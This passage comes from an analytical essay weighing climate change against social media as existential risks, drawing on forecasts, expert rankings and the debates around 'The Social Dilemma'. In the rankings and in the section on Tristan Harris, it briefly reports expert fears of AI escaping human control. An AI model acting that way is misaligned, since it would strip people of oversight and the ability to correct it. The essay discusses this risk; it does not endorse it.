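Recent research has made the mild cases seem less likely. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues found that climate models with low sensitivity, especially below 2.5°C, fail to reproduce the trend that satellites have measured in the heat entering and leaving the Earth. The same year James Hansen and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 4.5°C, though many climate scientists think that is too high.

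### Severe harm and global catastrophe

The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, malaria, diarrhoea and undernutrition. Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) estimated 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C. That is about 1 per cent of humanity, spread over 80 years. The estimate includes only deaths caused by temperature, and leaves out those from floods, failed harvests and war.

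Economists disagree about the cost of climate change. Models that add up the damage sector by sector suggest that 4°C of warming would make the world economy about 5 per cent smaller than it would otherwise be. Models based on past temperatures and economic growth put the loss at around 25 per cent. Even the larger loss would probably leave the average person richer than today, because most models project that incomes will rise several-fold by 2100. But the sector-by-sector models omit tipping points and conflict, and a global average doesn't show how the poorest countries would fare. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* quotes a UN warning that for small island states "the collapse of habitability has already begun", which makes the threat to those nations existential in the ordinary sense of the word.

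Climate change could cause a global catastrophe, which Kemp and colleagues define as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, now about two billion people, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The mortality estimates are far lower, so a catastrophe would have to come from something they leave out. Kemp and colleagues think the most likely causes of mass death are famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease carried by insects and other animals, perhaps several at once.

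Whether warming could cause an existential catastrophe is disputed, and the answer depends on the physical limits of each proposed route.

### Runaway warming

In a true runaway greenhouse, heat evaporates water, the vapour traps more heat, and the process continues until the oceans have boiled away, which would certainly kill everyone. In models, this takes a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 ppm, compared with roughly 430 ppm today.

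There probably isn't enough fossil fuel to get there. Estimates of recoverable carbon range from one to three trillion tonnes. Every 2.13 billion tonnes or so raises the CO2 concentration by 1 ppm, so burning all three trillion would add about 1,400 ppm if every tonne stayed in the air, for a total of a little over 1,800 ppm. Oceans and plants currently absorb about half of what we emit, which would bring the total down to around 1,100 ppm, or somewhat more if they absorb less as the planet warms.

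About 50 million years ago, the Earth was more than 10°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and early primates survived. The worst IPCC scenarios would bring back such temperatures by the next century, but species would have to adapt far faster than they have had to before. Kemp and colleagues also note that climate change played a role in all five of the great mass extinctions. This is a good reason to fear for other species, but much weaker evidence that humans would die out, because we can move, irrigate and grow different crops.

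A more plausible route to extreme warming is the loss of the low clouds that shade the subtropical oceans. In one set of simulations, these clouds broke up at about 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide, which caused roughly 8°C of further warming. Kemp and colleagues say that concentrations could approach this level by 2100, though this would require very high emissions. The simulations represented a small patch of cloud in detail and the rest of the atmosphere crudely, and the paper itself calls such effects "largely speculative". Warming on that scale could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Of the physical routes to existential catastrophe, cloud loss would be the hardest to rule out if the world went back to burning coal without limit.

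### Heat beyond human tolerance

People cool themselves by sweating, which works badly in humid air. Scientists measure the combination of heat and humidity with the *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within about six hours. Laboratory tests suggest that dangerous overheating starts several degrees lower.

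Kemp and colleagues use a simpler measure, the average temperature over a whole year. About 30 million people now live where it exceeds 29°C, and they estimate that around two billion will by 2070. But that estimate assumes rapid population growth and warming of 2.8°C by about 2070, while UNEP projects that current policies would lead to that much warming about thirty years later. Few people have lived with an average of 29°C, but it is not a limit on survival.

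They also cite an IPCC finding that life-threatening heat and humidity could affect 50 to 75 per cent of humanity by the end of the century. This is less catastrophic than it sounds. In the underlying research, by Camilo Mora and colleagues, being affected means facing at least 20 dangerous days a year, as about 30 per cent of people already did around the year 2000. Most people survive such days, especially if they have air conditioning and don't have to work outdoors.

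Heat would be likely to cause extinction only if it made nearly everywhere uninhabitable. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that 11 or 12°C of warming would at times push the places where most people now live past the 35°C wet-bulb limit. Even then, much of Canada, Scandinavia and Siberia would stay below it. Moving billions of people there could itself be catastrophic, but some would survive.

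### Collapse of food production

Farmers grow much of the world's grain in a few regions, so simultaneous bad harvests would be dangerous. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four largest maize regions by Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues. In that study, the chance that production falls by more than 10 per cent in all four regions in the same year rises from 7 per cent at 2°C of warming to 86 per cent at 4°C. The study gives these regions' share of the world's maize exports as 87 per cent. Kemp and colleagues describe this figure as a share of production, which would be much more food.

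Losing a tenth of the crop year after year would still raise prices sharply, and people in poor countries that import grain would go hungry. But the study assumes that farmers keep planting the same varieties in the same places. Most maize also feeds animals or becomes fuel, so there is a large reserve that people could eat instead. Studies that allow for better seeds and farming methods generally project more food per person in 2050 than today, even if the world is heading towards 4°C of warming.

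Extinction would require harvests to fail almost everywhere for years, including in cold countries where warming lengthens the growing season. None of these studies projects that. A global famine is easier to imagine, particularly if governments respond to shortages by banning exports.

### Interacting tipping points

A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The IPCC has identified 15 parts that may have one. In one model, the West Antarctic ice sheet begins an irreversible decline at about 2°C of warming, which current policies would exceed. Its loss could raise sea levels by about five metres and flood many of the world's largest cities, although this would probably take centuries. At 6 to 9°C, the East Antarctic ice sheet could slowly add more than 40 metres.

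The collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, could cause damage sooner. It would cool northern Europe and probably weaken the monsoons that water crops in India and West Africa. In 2025 Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined model runs that extend well past 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation shut down in 70 per cent of high-emission runs, 37 per cent of intermediate ones and 25 per cent of low ones. Some earlier estimates were far lower. Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026) reports that UNEP warned in September 2026 that exceeding 1.5°C raises the risk of pushing this circulation, the ice sheets and the Amazon rainforest past tipping points.

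The existential worry is a cascade, in which each change sets off the next. The formula for the knock-on effects of a calmer feed works here as well. If each degree of warming releases enough extra greenhouse gas to cause a further f degrees, then:

total warming = initial warming ÷ (1 − f)

With initial warming of 2.8°C, the total is 3.1°C if f is 0.1 and 5.6°C if f is 0.5. If f reached 1, the warming would feed itself without limit. (Climate sensitivity already includes fast feedbacks such as water vapour, so f covers only slower ones.)

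Thawing permafrost, the frozen ground of the Arctic, is the best-known example. The IPCC's central estimate is that each degree of warming releases about 18 billion tonnes of carbon from permafrost by 2100. That is 66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would add about 0.03°C at UNEP's rate of 0.1°C per 200 billion tonnes. Methane, abrupt thawing and dying forests would add more, but f would still be far below 1. A cascade could make a bad outcome much worse over centuries in which people can no longer stop it, but it would not make the planet uninhabitable by any known mechanism.

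### The "Climate Endgame" debate

Kemp and colleagues argue that scientists have neglected the worst cases. Climate reports have focused on warming of 1.5 and 2°C because governments set those targets, and there are few studies of warming above 3°C relative to its likelihood. Climate scientists also tend to avoid sounding alarmist. Kemp and colleagues don't claim that extinction is likely or estimate its probability. They propose a research programme and a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the proposal but pointed out that the paper offers no new data.

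Kemp and colleagues are mainly concerned with how several problems might combine, so the physical limits above only partly address their argument. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if a war or pandemic stopped the flights, the suppressed warming would return within years, just when the survivors were least able to cope. Studying heat, crops and sea level separately would miss this risk.

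Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophic climate scenarios but thought these already got too much attention. Their main example was RCP8.5, a very high emissions pathway used throughout the research. Kemp and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* that how often such scenarios appear is a poor measure of how well researchers have studied catastrophe. They have a point, because a researcher can use RCP8.5 to project maize yields in Iowa without studying how a government would respond if the maize ran out.

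Later developments have supported Burgess and colleagues on emissions. The 2022 paper on worst cases noted that RCP8.5 matched total emissions up to then, but acknowledged that cheap renewable energy might change this. Scientists designing scenarios for the next generation of climate models have since judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 implausible.

John Halstead, a researcher who spent more than a year on the question, reached the most confident conclusion against climate change being a serious existential risk. According to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, 19 experts vetted his report, which found the risk negligible. He struggled to get the chance of extinction from direct effects above one in 100,000. His best guess for indirect effects, chiefly a war between great powers, was of the same order of magnitude.

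Estimates that small are reliable only if the argument has no serious gaps. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that Halstead has overlooked an important mechanism, and that if he has, the chance of an existential catastrophe is one in ten. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in 10,000, ten times his estimate. This suggests that putting the risk at one in 100,000 requires a better understanding of societies under stress than anyone has, though it doesn't show that the risk is large.

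One of Halstead's reasons for optimism has also weakened. He expected climate policy to strengthen, citing the large climate law that the United States passed in 2022, but the country has since rolled back much of its climate policy. The rollback matters more for the expected harm than for the risk of extinction, since the most likely warming is still close to his figure of 2.7°C.

Toby Ord, who had put the existential risk from climate change this century at about one in 1,000, takes a position between the two. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he judged that the risk was falling because emissions were coming under control and scientists had become more confident that climate sensitivity is not extreme. When challenged on this point in an online discussion of the work, one participant replied that the long run of record heat was worrying and that "mixed" might be a better summary. The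 findings of 2025 and 2026 are also mixed, since extreme emissions look less likely than in 2020 but low sensitivity and a stable Atlantic circulation look less certain.

The disagreement is partly about how to treat ignorance. Halstead looks for a mechanism that could make climate change an existential risk and finds each candidate too weak. Kemp and colleagues think that not knowing how likely the worst outcomes are is a reason to investigate them. Both can be right, because a risk can deserve far more research and still turn out to be very small.

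### The evidence behind the two threats

Scientists can estimate the danger from warming this closely because they know from laboratory work how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, track the planet's energy with satellites, and can compare models with climates of the distant past. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues also found that 14 of 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007 matched the warming that followed, after adjusting for differences between projected and actual emissions. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Scenarios and Reality* says models have captured human-caused warming "stunningly well".

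Social media research has no equivalent of climate science's long records and tested models. Researchers know how ranking formulas work and have measured how a few months of a different feed affects the average American. But they have no records of societies that lived with such feeds for a century, and no model that correctly predicted polarisation a decade ahead. Scientists can at least put a range on the f for permafrost, while nobody has measured the r for hostility that spreads from person to person.

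The evidence about climate change is much stronger on the physics than on how people would respond. A climate model can project the temperature in Lagos in 2090 but not whether Nigeria's government would survive that heat. When Kemp and colleagues describe fragile states failing one after another, they rely on the same poorly tested ideas about social collapse as Harris does when he says that a divided society cannot heal itself. The strongest evidence therefore concerns the direct routes from climate change to extinction, and it is mostly reassuring.

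## Where expert rankings and forecasts place the two threats

Several groups have ranked the dangers facing the world, and their lists differ mostly because they asked different questions, consulted different people and looked different distances ahead. In one well-known survey, misinformation ranks second and major changes to the climate system rank twenty-fourth. The best-known table of existential risks has a row for climate change but none for social media.

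### Estimates of existential risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave his best guess at the chance that each of the main dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He put climate change at 1 in 1,000, the same as nuclear war, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and AI that escapes human control at 1 in 10. His total for all dangers was 1 in 6, so climate change made up less than 1 per cent of it.

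Ord gave no new numbers in his 2024 talk, because he mostly rounds to the nearest factor of ten and none of the risks had changed that much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while AI and pandemics had changed a lot without clearly getting better or worse. He gave two reasons for the fall in climate risk. Lower emissions had reduced the danger, and a narrower range for climate sensitivity showed that it had been smaller all along. When he wrote the book, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that sensitivity was above 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from those cases.

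Social media appears in neither the table nor the talk. That doesn't mean Ord considered it and found the risk negligible, because his table also has rows for unforeseen dangers (1 in 30) and other human-made ones (1 in 50), and a permanent dictatorship that social media had helped to create would belong in one of those. He comes closest to the film's worry when he says that people united against Covid for a few months and then split along the usual national and political lines. But he treats this division as a weakness in our defences against other threats.

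Ord's figures are one man's judgment, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, gathered forecasts from 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people who had predicted political and economic events unusually well over a year or two. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent.

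Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, puts the superforecasters' medians next to Ord's figures. With climate change and social media added, the comparison looks like this:

| Danger | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within about a century |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% |
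| Climate change | No figure | 0.1% |
| Social media | No figure | No figure |

The gap in the climate row is surprising, since climate change was one of the tournament's subjects. Superforecasters predicted 2.6°C of warming by 2100 and experts predicted 2.55°C, but the published results have no forecast of extinction from that warming. The "non-anthropogenic" risk category doesn't include global warming either, because that category is for asteroids, solar flares and other dangers outside human control.

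A reliable figure for climate change can't be worked out by subtracting the other risks from the total. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural dangers add up to about 0.47 per cent, and their median for extinction from any cause was 1 per cent. The difference is roughly half a percentage point, which would have to cover everything else, including climate change and any risk from social media. But the institute asked about total risk as a separate question, and medians from separate questions don't have to add up, so the difference could just as easily reflect how people answer as what they fear.

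The tournament's definitions also make it a poor test of either threat. It counted an event as a catastrophe if more than 10 per cent of humanity, or about 800 million people, died within five years. Daniel Bressler's estimate of 83 million extra deaths from heat by 2100 would fall far short of that even if they all came at once. For extinction, the population had to drop below 5,000. The film's argument could most plausibly lead to a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which would meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe but not the tournament's definition of extinction.

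The forecasters could still have brought up social media when they wrote about AI, since the software that ranks a feed is a form of AI. Hadshar's summary of their arguments includes bioweapons, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains among the ways AI might wipe people out, but nothing about recommendation systems. This is weak evidence that the forecasters didn't think of feeds as a way to kill everyone, though nobody asked them about feeds directly.

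Superforecasters did give a figure for climate change in a separate project, a set of 22 forecasts that the Forethought Foundation, a research group, commissioned to accompany William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. The summary, *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change*, gives a 1 per cent chance that humanity will die out by 2100 with climate change as a necessary cause, even if other causes were needed too. This broad definition would include extinction in a war that would not have happened without a drought caused by climate change.

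This figure fits badly with the tournament's. If the chance of extinction from all causes is 1 per cent, and the chance of an extinction that needed climate change is also 1 per cent, then climate change would have to be essential to every way humanity might die out, including extinction caused by AI. The figure also fits badly with the forecasters' written comments, since most of them saw no way for climate change to end the species, though some thought it might kill billions. They may have found it hard to choose a number much smaller than 1 per cent, or people may give a danger more weight when they consider it alone.

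John Halstead put the risk from climate change at around one in 100,000, Ord at one in 1,000 and the superforecasters at one in 100. They define the risk differently, but a thousandfold range is still very large. There are no comparable estimates for social media.

### Lists of problems and hazards

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation on whose podcast Robert Wiblin interviewed Tristan Harris, publishes a list of the world's most pressing problems. AI has come first for years, engineered pandemics have been near the top, and climate change has usually been lower. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good one more person could do by working on them, which depends on how big the problem is, how easy it is to make progress and how few people are already trying. Climate change scores lower on the last of these because the world spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, so a low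 place on the list doesn't mean that 80,000 Hours thinks the danger is small.

80,000 Hours is also one of the few groups in this field to have considered recommendation systems. Around 2020 it included them in a longer list of issues that might deserve more attention, because work on them might help with AI safety and better systems might improve political debate. It didn't estimate the risk from these systems.

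RAND, an American research institute, published a *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024 that covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade because of human-made dangers. Congress had chosen the threats to study in a 2022 law and left out social media, so the omission reflects lawmakers' priorities rather than RAND's view of the risk.

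### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for another 74 years, so the tournament's organisers used "reciprocal scoring" to reward careful work. Each participant gave a forecast and guessed what the others would say, and the best guessers won more money. Hadshar reports that the best guessers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. If people who predict others' views well also predict the future well, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who had discussed forecasting together for years.

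Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, describes a more basic problem in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). (This is again the producer Keiran Harris.) Karger says that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. Most of what they know about good forecasting comes from questions where the true chance was between 20 and 80 per cent, and a risk of one in 1,000 is far outside that range.

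The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's knowledge does. The institute also surveyed the public, asking some people for a percentage and others for odds, such as 1 in 10,000. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the people who gave odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and that it was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would be as large as the whole range of estimates for climate change.

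The sample of experts is also unusual. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a high priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Around half of the experts dropped out before the end. Those who stayed may have been the ones who thought such questions were worth months of effort, and such people probably worry more than most about existential risk.

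*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed the views of the experts or the superforecasters. Events haven't yet shown which group to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. One blogger, in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, concluded that none of the combined forecasts of existential risk looks reliable.

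The order of the risks is somewhat more trustworthy than their estimated size. People who gave a high number for one danger tended to give high numbers for the others, so much of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general. Ord and the superforecasters agree that AI is more likely than nuclear war to end humanity, and that nuclear war is more likely to do so than natural dangers are. But Ord thinks engineered diseases are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as dangerous as engineered diseases. Ord's ranking includes climate change, but nobody's includes social media, so these estimates can't show that social media is the smaller risk, and no forecast supports the claim that it is the greater one.

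### Surveys of global risks

Misinformation ranks much higher in the World Economic Forum's annual survey. The Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, surveys people in business, universities, governments and charities. For the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), respondents rated the likely impact of 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten on a scale from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the scores. About 1,100 people answered that part of the survey. The largest group, 38 per cent of the full sample, came from business.

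Neither climate change nor social media is one of the 33 risks. The World Economic Forum classes climate change as a "structural force", a long-term shift that affects many risks at once. We have to look at narrower items instead:

| Item | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Societal polarisation | 3 | 9 |
| Online harms | 12 | 18 |
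| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |

None of the first three items is social media itself. False information also comes from governments, television and AI chatbots, and Americans were polarised before Facebook. If we take misinformation as the closest match for the film's concern, the order of the two threats depends on the time frame. The same survey respondents ranked misinformation above every climate item over two years, but ranked extreme weather, ecosystem collapse and changes to Earth systems above it over ten.

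Misinformation's high place in the two-year ranking also doesn't show that it is an existential risk, because the survey didn't ask about extinction or permanent collapse. The Forum counts something as a global risk if it would harm a significant proportion of the world's economy, population or natural resources, which a bad recession would do. In the two-year ranking, inflation is 21st, while biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are 28th. Respondents presumably don't think inflation is more likely than nuclear weapons to end humanity. They were rating likely impact, and inflation is much more likely than nuclear war to do noticeable damage within two years.

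Here is how one expert could reasonably give both orders. The numbers are invented:

| | Misinformation | Abrupt change in the climate system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious damage within two years | 90% | 2% |
| Size of that damage, out of 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Likely impact (chance × size) | 9 | 1.2 |
| Chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe this century | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

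The expert thinks misinformation is more than seven times as serious as climate change over two years, but that climate change is a hundred times as likely to end civilisation for good over the century. These beliefs are consistent. Misinformation is doing harm now, but societies can recover from most of it. Abrupt climate change probably won't happen by 2028, but if it came it could do irreversible damage. So the two-year ranking doesn't show which threat is the greater existential risk.

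In its account of the results, the World Economic Forum calls environmental risks "existential" and says this is why people of all ages and professions keep putting them at the top of the ten-year list. This is the Forum's interpretation, and it never asked respondents for a probability.

### The argument over the 2024 ranking

The Forum's survey drew its strongest criticism in January 2024, when misinformation ranked as the top risk for the next two years. Extreme weather was second and war between states was fifth. The Forum explained that around three billion people would vote in elections during that period, and that false information, some of it made with AI, could make the results look illegitimate and set off unrest.

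Many people found the result odd while there were wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The American forecaster Nate Silver objected that misinformation isn't a coherent concept, since people use the word for everything from faked videos to opinions they dislike. The philosopher Dan Williams has argued that misinformation is often a symptom of distrust. On this view, people who already distrust doctors or governments look for stories that justify their distrust, and removing the stories would not remove it. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that most viewers of extremist videos on YouTube were already hostile when the researchers began tracking them.

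Sander van der Linden, Lee McIntyre and Stephan Lewandowsky, who study misinformation, defended the concern that month in *The Conversation*. They argued that falsehoods can affect how people vote and behave, and that calling disinformation a mere symptom ignores the people who produce it on purpose. In a longer reply later in 2024, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues responded to the argument that few people see much misinformation. They said studies that reach this result tend to define misinformation narrowly and so miss material that is misleading without being plainly false.

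The reply works well against the view that misinformation is harmless, but less well as a defence of ranking it first. The two years are now over, and the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan each killed tens of thousands of people or more. It is hard to name anything worse that misinformation did in that time. A defender could say that propaganda helped keep those wars going, but then the same deaths are counted under both war and misinformation, just as Jaron Lanier's prediction in the film counts harm from warming as harm from social media.

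In 2025, misinformation again ranked first among risks for the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war, while environmental dangers again dominated the ten-year list, as IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon* reports. In 2026, misinformation fell to second behind "geoeconomic confrontation" (governments using tariffs, sanctions and supply chains against each other), which had jumped eight places after a year of trade disputes. A ranking that moves this much with the news is probably a good record of what leaders are worried about, but it is not much use for measuring a risk that builds up over a century.

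### The United Nations and the Doomsday Clock

The United Nations published its own Global Risk Report in 2025, based on a survey of about 1,100 people in 136 countries. The survey asked how important each of 28 risks was and how well prepared international institutions were to deal with it. Environmental dangers, including a failure to act on climate change, ranked among the most important risks, while misinformation was among those for which the world seemed least prepared. A threat can rank high for lack of preparation because governments have neglected it, even if others could do far more damage. Misinformation has nothing comparable to the annual UN conference held on climate change since 1995.

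The Doomsday Clock is the most famous warning of this kind and the hardest to turn into a comparison. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, has published it since 1947. Midnight stands for a catastrophe that humanity brings on itself. A board of experts sets the hands, and in January 2026 it moved them from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest they have ever been. The number isn't a probability, and the board doesn't calculate it from a formula or say how many of the seconds are due to each danger.

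Climate change has been one of the board's main subjects since 2007, alongside nuclear weapons. In its 2025 statement, by contrast, the board called the spread of false information and conspiracy theories a "threat multiplier" because it makes nuclear, climate and biological dangers worse by making it harder for people to agree on a response. At the 2026 announcement, the journalist Maria Ressa, who also appears in *The Social Dilemma*, argued that nobody can deal with nuclear weapons, climate change or AI until people share the same facts again. Her argument is nearly the same as Harris's "problem beneath other problems", and the board's authority gives it some weight. But it is a claim about which problem must be solved first, and neither Ressa nor the board said that misinformation is more likely than climate change to destroy civilisation.

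### The rankings side by side

| Source | Question | Who answers | Period | Climate change | Social media or misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Chance of existential catastrophe | One philosopher | About 100 years | 1 in 1,000 in 2020; lower in 2024 | Not listed |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Chance of extinction or mass death | 169 experts and superforecasters | To 2100 | No published extinction forecast | No published forecast |
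| *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* | Chance that climate change is a necessary cause of extinction | Superforecasters | To 2100 | 1 in 100 | Outside the question |
| 80,000 Hours | Where one more person can do most good | Its own researchers | No fixed period | Below AI and pandemics | Recommendation systems on a longer list of possible issues |
| RAND | How serious the threats named by Congress are | Its own researchers | Mainly the next decade | One of six hazards | Not on Congress's list |
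| World Economic Forum | Likely impact | About 1,100 leaders and experts in 2026 | 2 and 10 years | Extreme weather 4th, then 1st | Misinformation 2nd, then 4th |
| United Nations | Importance and preparedness | About 1,100 people in 136 countries | Current and future risks | Among the most important | Among the least prepared for |
| Doomsday Clock | How close humanity is to disaster | A board of experts | No fixed period | A main threat | Makes other threats worse |

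Social media features less in the answers as the questions move from present harm towards extinction. However, no one in these cases estimated its existential risk and found it negligible. Ord and the tournament's organisers gave it no number, and RAND was working from someone else's list. 80,000 Hours and the *Bulletin* did consider it, but they mostly discussed how it affects other problems.

Ord's omission of social media is modest evidence against a large direct risk, because he spent years looking for ways that humanity's future could end and would probably have included an obvious one. But people who study existential risk are more likely to come from philosophy, physics or computer science than from the study of media or democracy. They may have missed slow political decay because few of them were looking for it.

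### Where the film's speakers now put the danger

Tristan Harris has changed his own ranking of the threats since the film. In January 2023, people at AI companies called him and Aza Raskin, a fellow co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, to tell them that a big jump in what AI could do was coming and that competition between the companies was out of control. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Harris told Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026 that the calls were like hearing from the Robert Oppenheimers inside the Manhattan Project, and admitted that he hadn't really been following AI until then. He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people and made a presentation called *The AI Dilemma*, and their organisation made what he calls a "full pivot" to AI.

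He sees the two dangers as connected. He told Hagens that social media was "like a little baby AI" that only chose which posts to show people and in what order. He thinks even that was enough to wreck democracies, produce the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetimes and shorten everyone's attention spans, so he asks what a far more capable system could do.

That makes AI the greater danger in Harris's eyes, though he doesn't give a numbered ranking. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he says AI differs from every earlier technology because automating intelligence, which people use to develop science, weapons and other technology, would speed up all of them at once. He also says that AI is grown more than it is programmed, and that its makers can't tell in advance what it will be able to do. Neither point applies to a feed that sorts videos. He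 told Hagens that AI offers "a positive infinity of benefit and a negative infinity of risk", a much bigger claim than he made for social media even in the film.

Harris's baby comparison assumes that social media did everything he blames it for, and the studies of feeds and of whole countries don't support that. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that dislike between parties fell in half of the rich countries they studied. If social media did less damage than Harris thinks, his argument from social media to AI is weaker, but his separate arguments about what AI can do aren't affected.

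Harris also now talks about social media as something people could repair. When Hagens asked what was new, he jokingly described a world in which a lawsuit had forced the companies to reward agreement instead of outrage, and dating apps had to pay for local events. In that world, polarisation had dropped by about 30 per cent because people were less lonely. In the April interview he suggested that just removing autoplaying videos would noticeably change how people feel. These are hopes rather than forecasts, but in them, as in the film's closing scenes, society can still heal itself. His greatest fear about AI is that humanity loses control, and he doesn't suggest that a lawsuit could fix that afterwards.

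The film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. The Center for Humane Technology promotes it alongside seven principles for AI, one of which calls for internationally agreed limits. Harris told Democracy Now! in 2026 that companies and governments are in an arms race over AI, and that this will change only when they fear losing together more than they fear losing to each other. He used to make a similar argument about companies competing for attention.

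Harris has moved on to a machine that might escape human control, the danger Ord ranked highest in his 2020 table, but Lanier is still worried about roughly what he described in *The Social Dilemma*, with newer software as the cause. In a 2023 interview with *The Guardian*, he said the danger was that AI would drive us insane rather than destroy us, meaning that people would become unable to understand one another. He thought this could eventually lead to our extinction.

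## Whether social media makes other catastrophes more likely

Lanier fears that people will stop understanding one another. A society in that state might fail to deal with a war or a pandemic, so social media could contribute to deaths without causing them directly. This is step 6 of the film's argument, and it is the best reason to call social media an existential matter, because even a small effect on very large dangers could add a lot of risk. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Tristan Harris agreed that people's loss of a shared reality was among the worst harms to what he called "the life support systems of society".

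### What the effective altruists made of the film

In autumn 2020, Barry Grimes started a discussion of the film on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where members of that movement debate which problems matter most. In *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*, he suggested that Harris's claim might fit the second half of Bostrom's definition, a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, even if it didn't fit the first half, extinction.

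One early commenter, who hadn't seen the film, thought many of social media's effects were terrible but didn't see how they could lead to existential catastrophe. The only route they could think of was surveillance by technology companies leading to a worldwide dystopia that nobody could escape. Another participant linked to studies that question how common fake news and echo chambers are, and to a book by Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are less gullible than many think.

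A third participant argued that recommendation systems are a major risk factor because they direct billions of people, including the brightest, away from the most pressing problems. The participant wrote that if everybody cared about political scandals during a pandemic much worse than Covid-19, people would be far less likely to stop it.

This argument needs a comparison with the time before social media, when people also ignored important problems. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, note that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. The treaty took effect in 1975, decades before Facebook existed, so Facebook can't explain most of the years that governments have neglected it. Some dangers also need very little public attention.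 Astronomers, for example, have found nearly all the asteroids big enough to threaten civilisation without most people paying attention.

### How to measure a risk factor

Ord measures a risk factor by asking how much safer the world would be without it:

contribution of a factor = total existential risk as things are − total risk if the factor were at its minimum

His main example is war between great powers. He estimates that about a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if we knew the great powers would not fight each other. A tenth of 1 in 6 is 1 in 60, which is far more than the direct risk he gives for climate change.

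Suppose that reducing social media's harm to its minimum would cut total risk by 1 per cent. Total risk would fall from 16.67 to 16.5 per cent, a difference of about 0.17 percentage points, or 1 in 600. That is more than Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Social media would have to account for only 0.6 per cent of total risk to match that. The 1 per cent is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure.

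Another of Ord's estimates supports the film's case. Ord assumes in his 1 in 6 estimate that humanity will start to take these dangers seriously, and he thinks the risk would be about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on as usual. To simplify, suppose those are the only two possibilities. Anything that makes a serious response one percentage point less likely then adds 1 in 600 to the total risk. Harris worries about social media's effect on this sort of response, and an effect of one point doesn't sound absurd.

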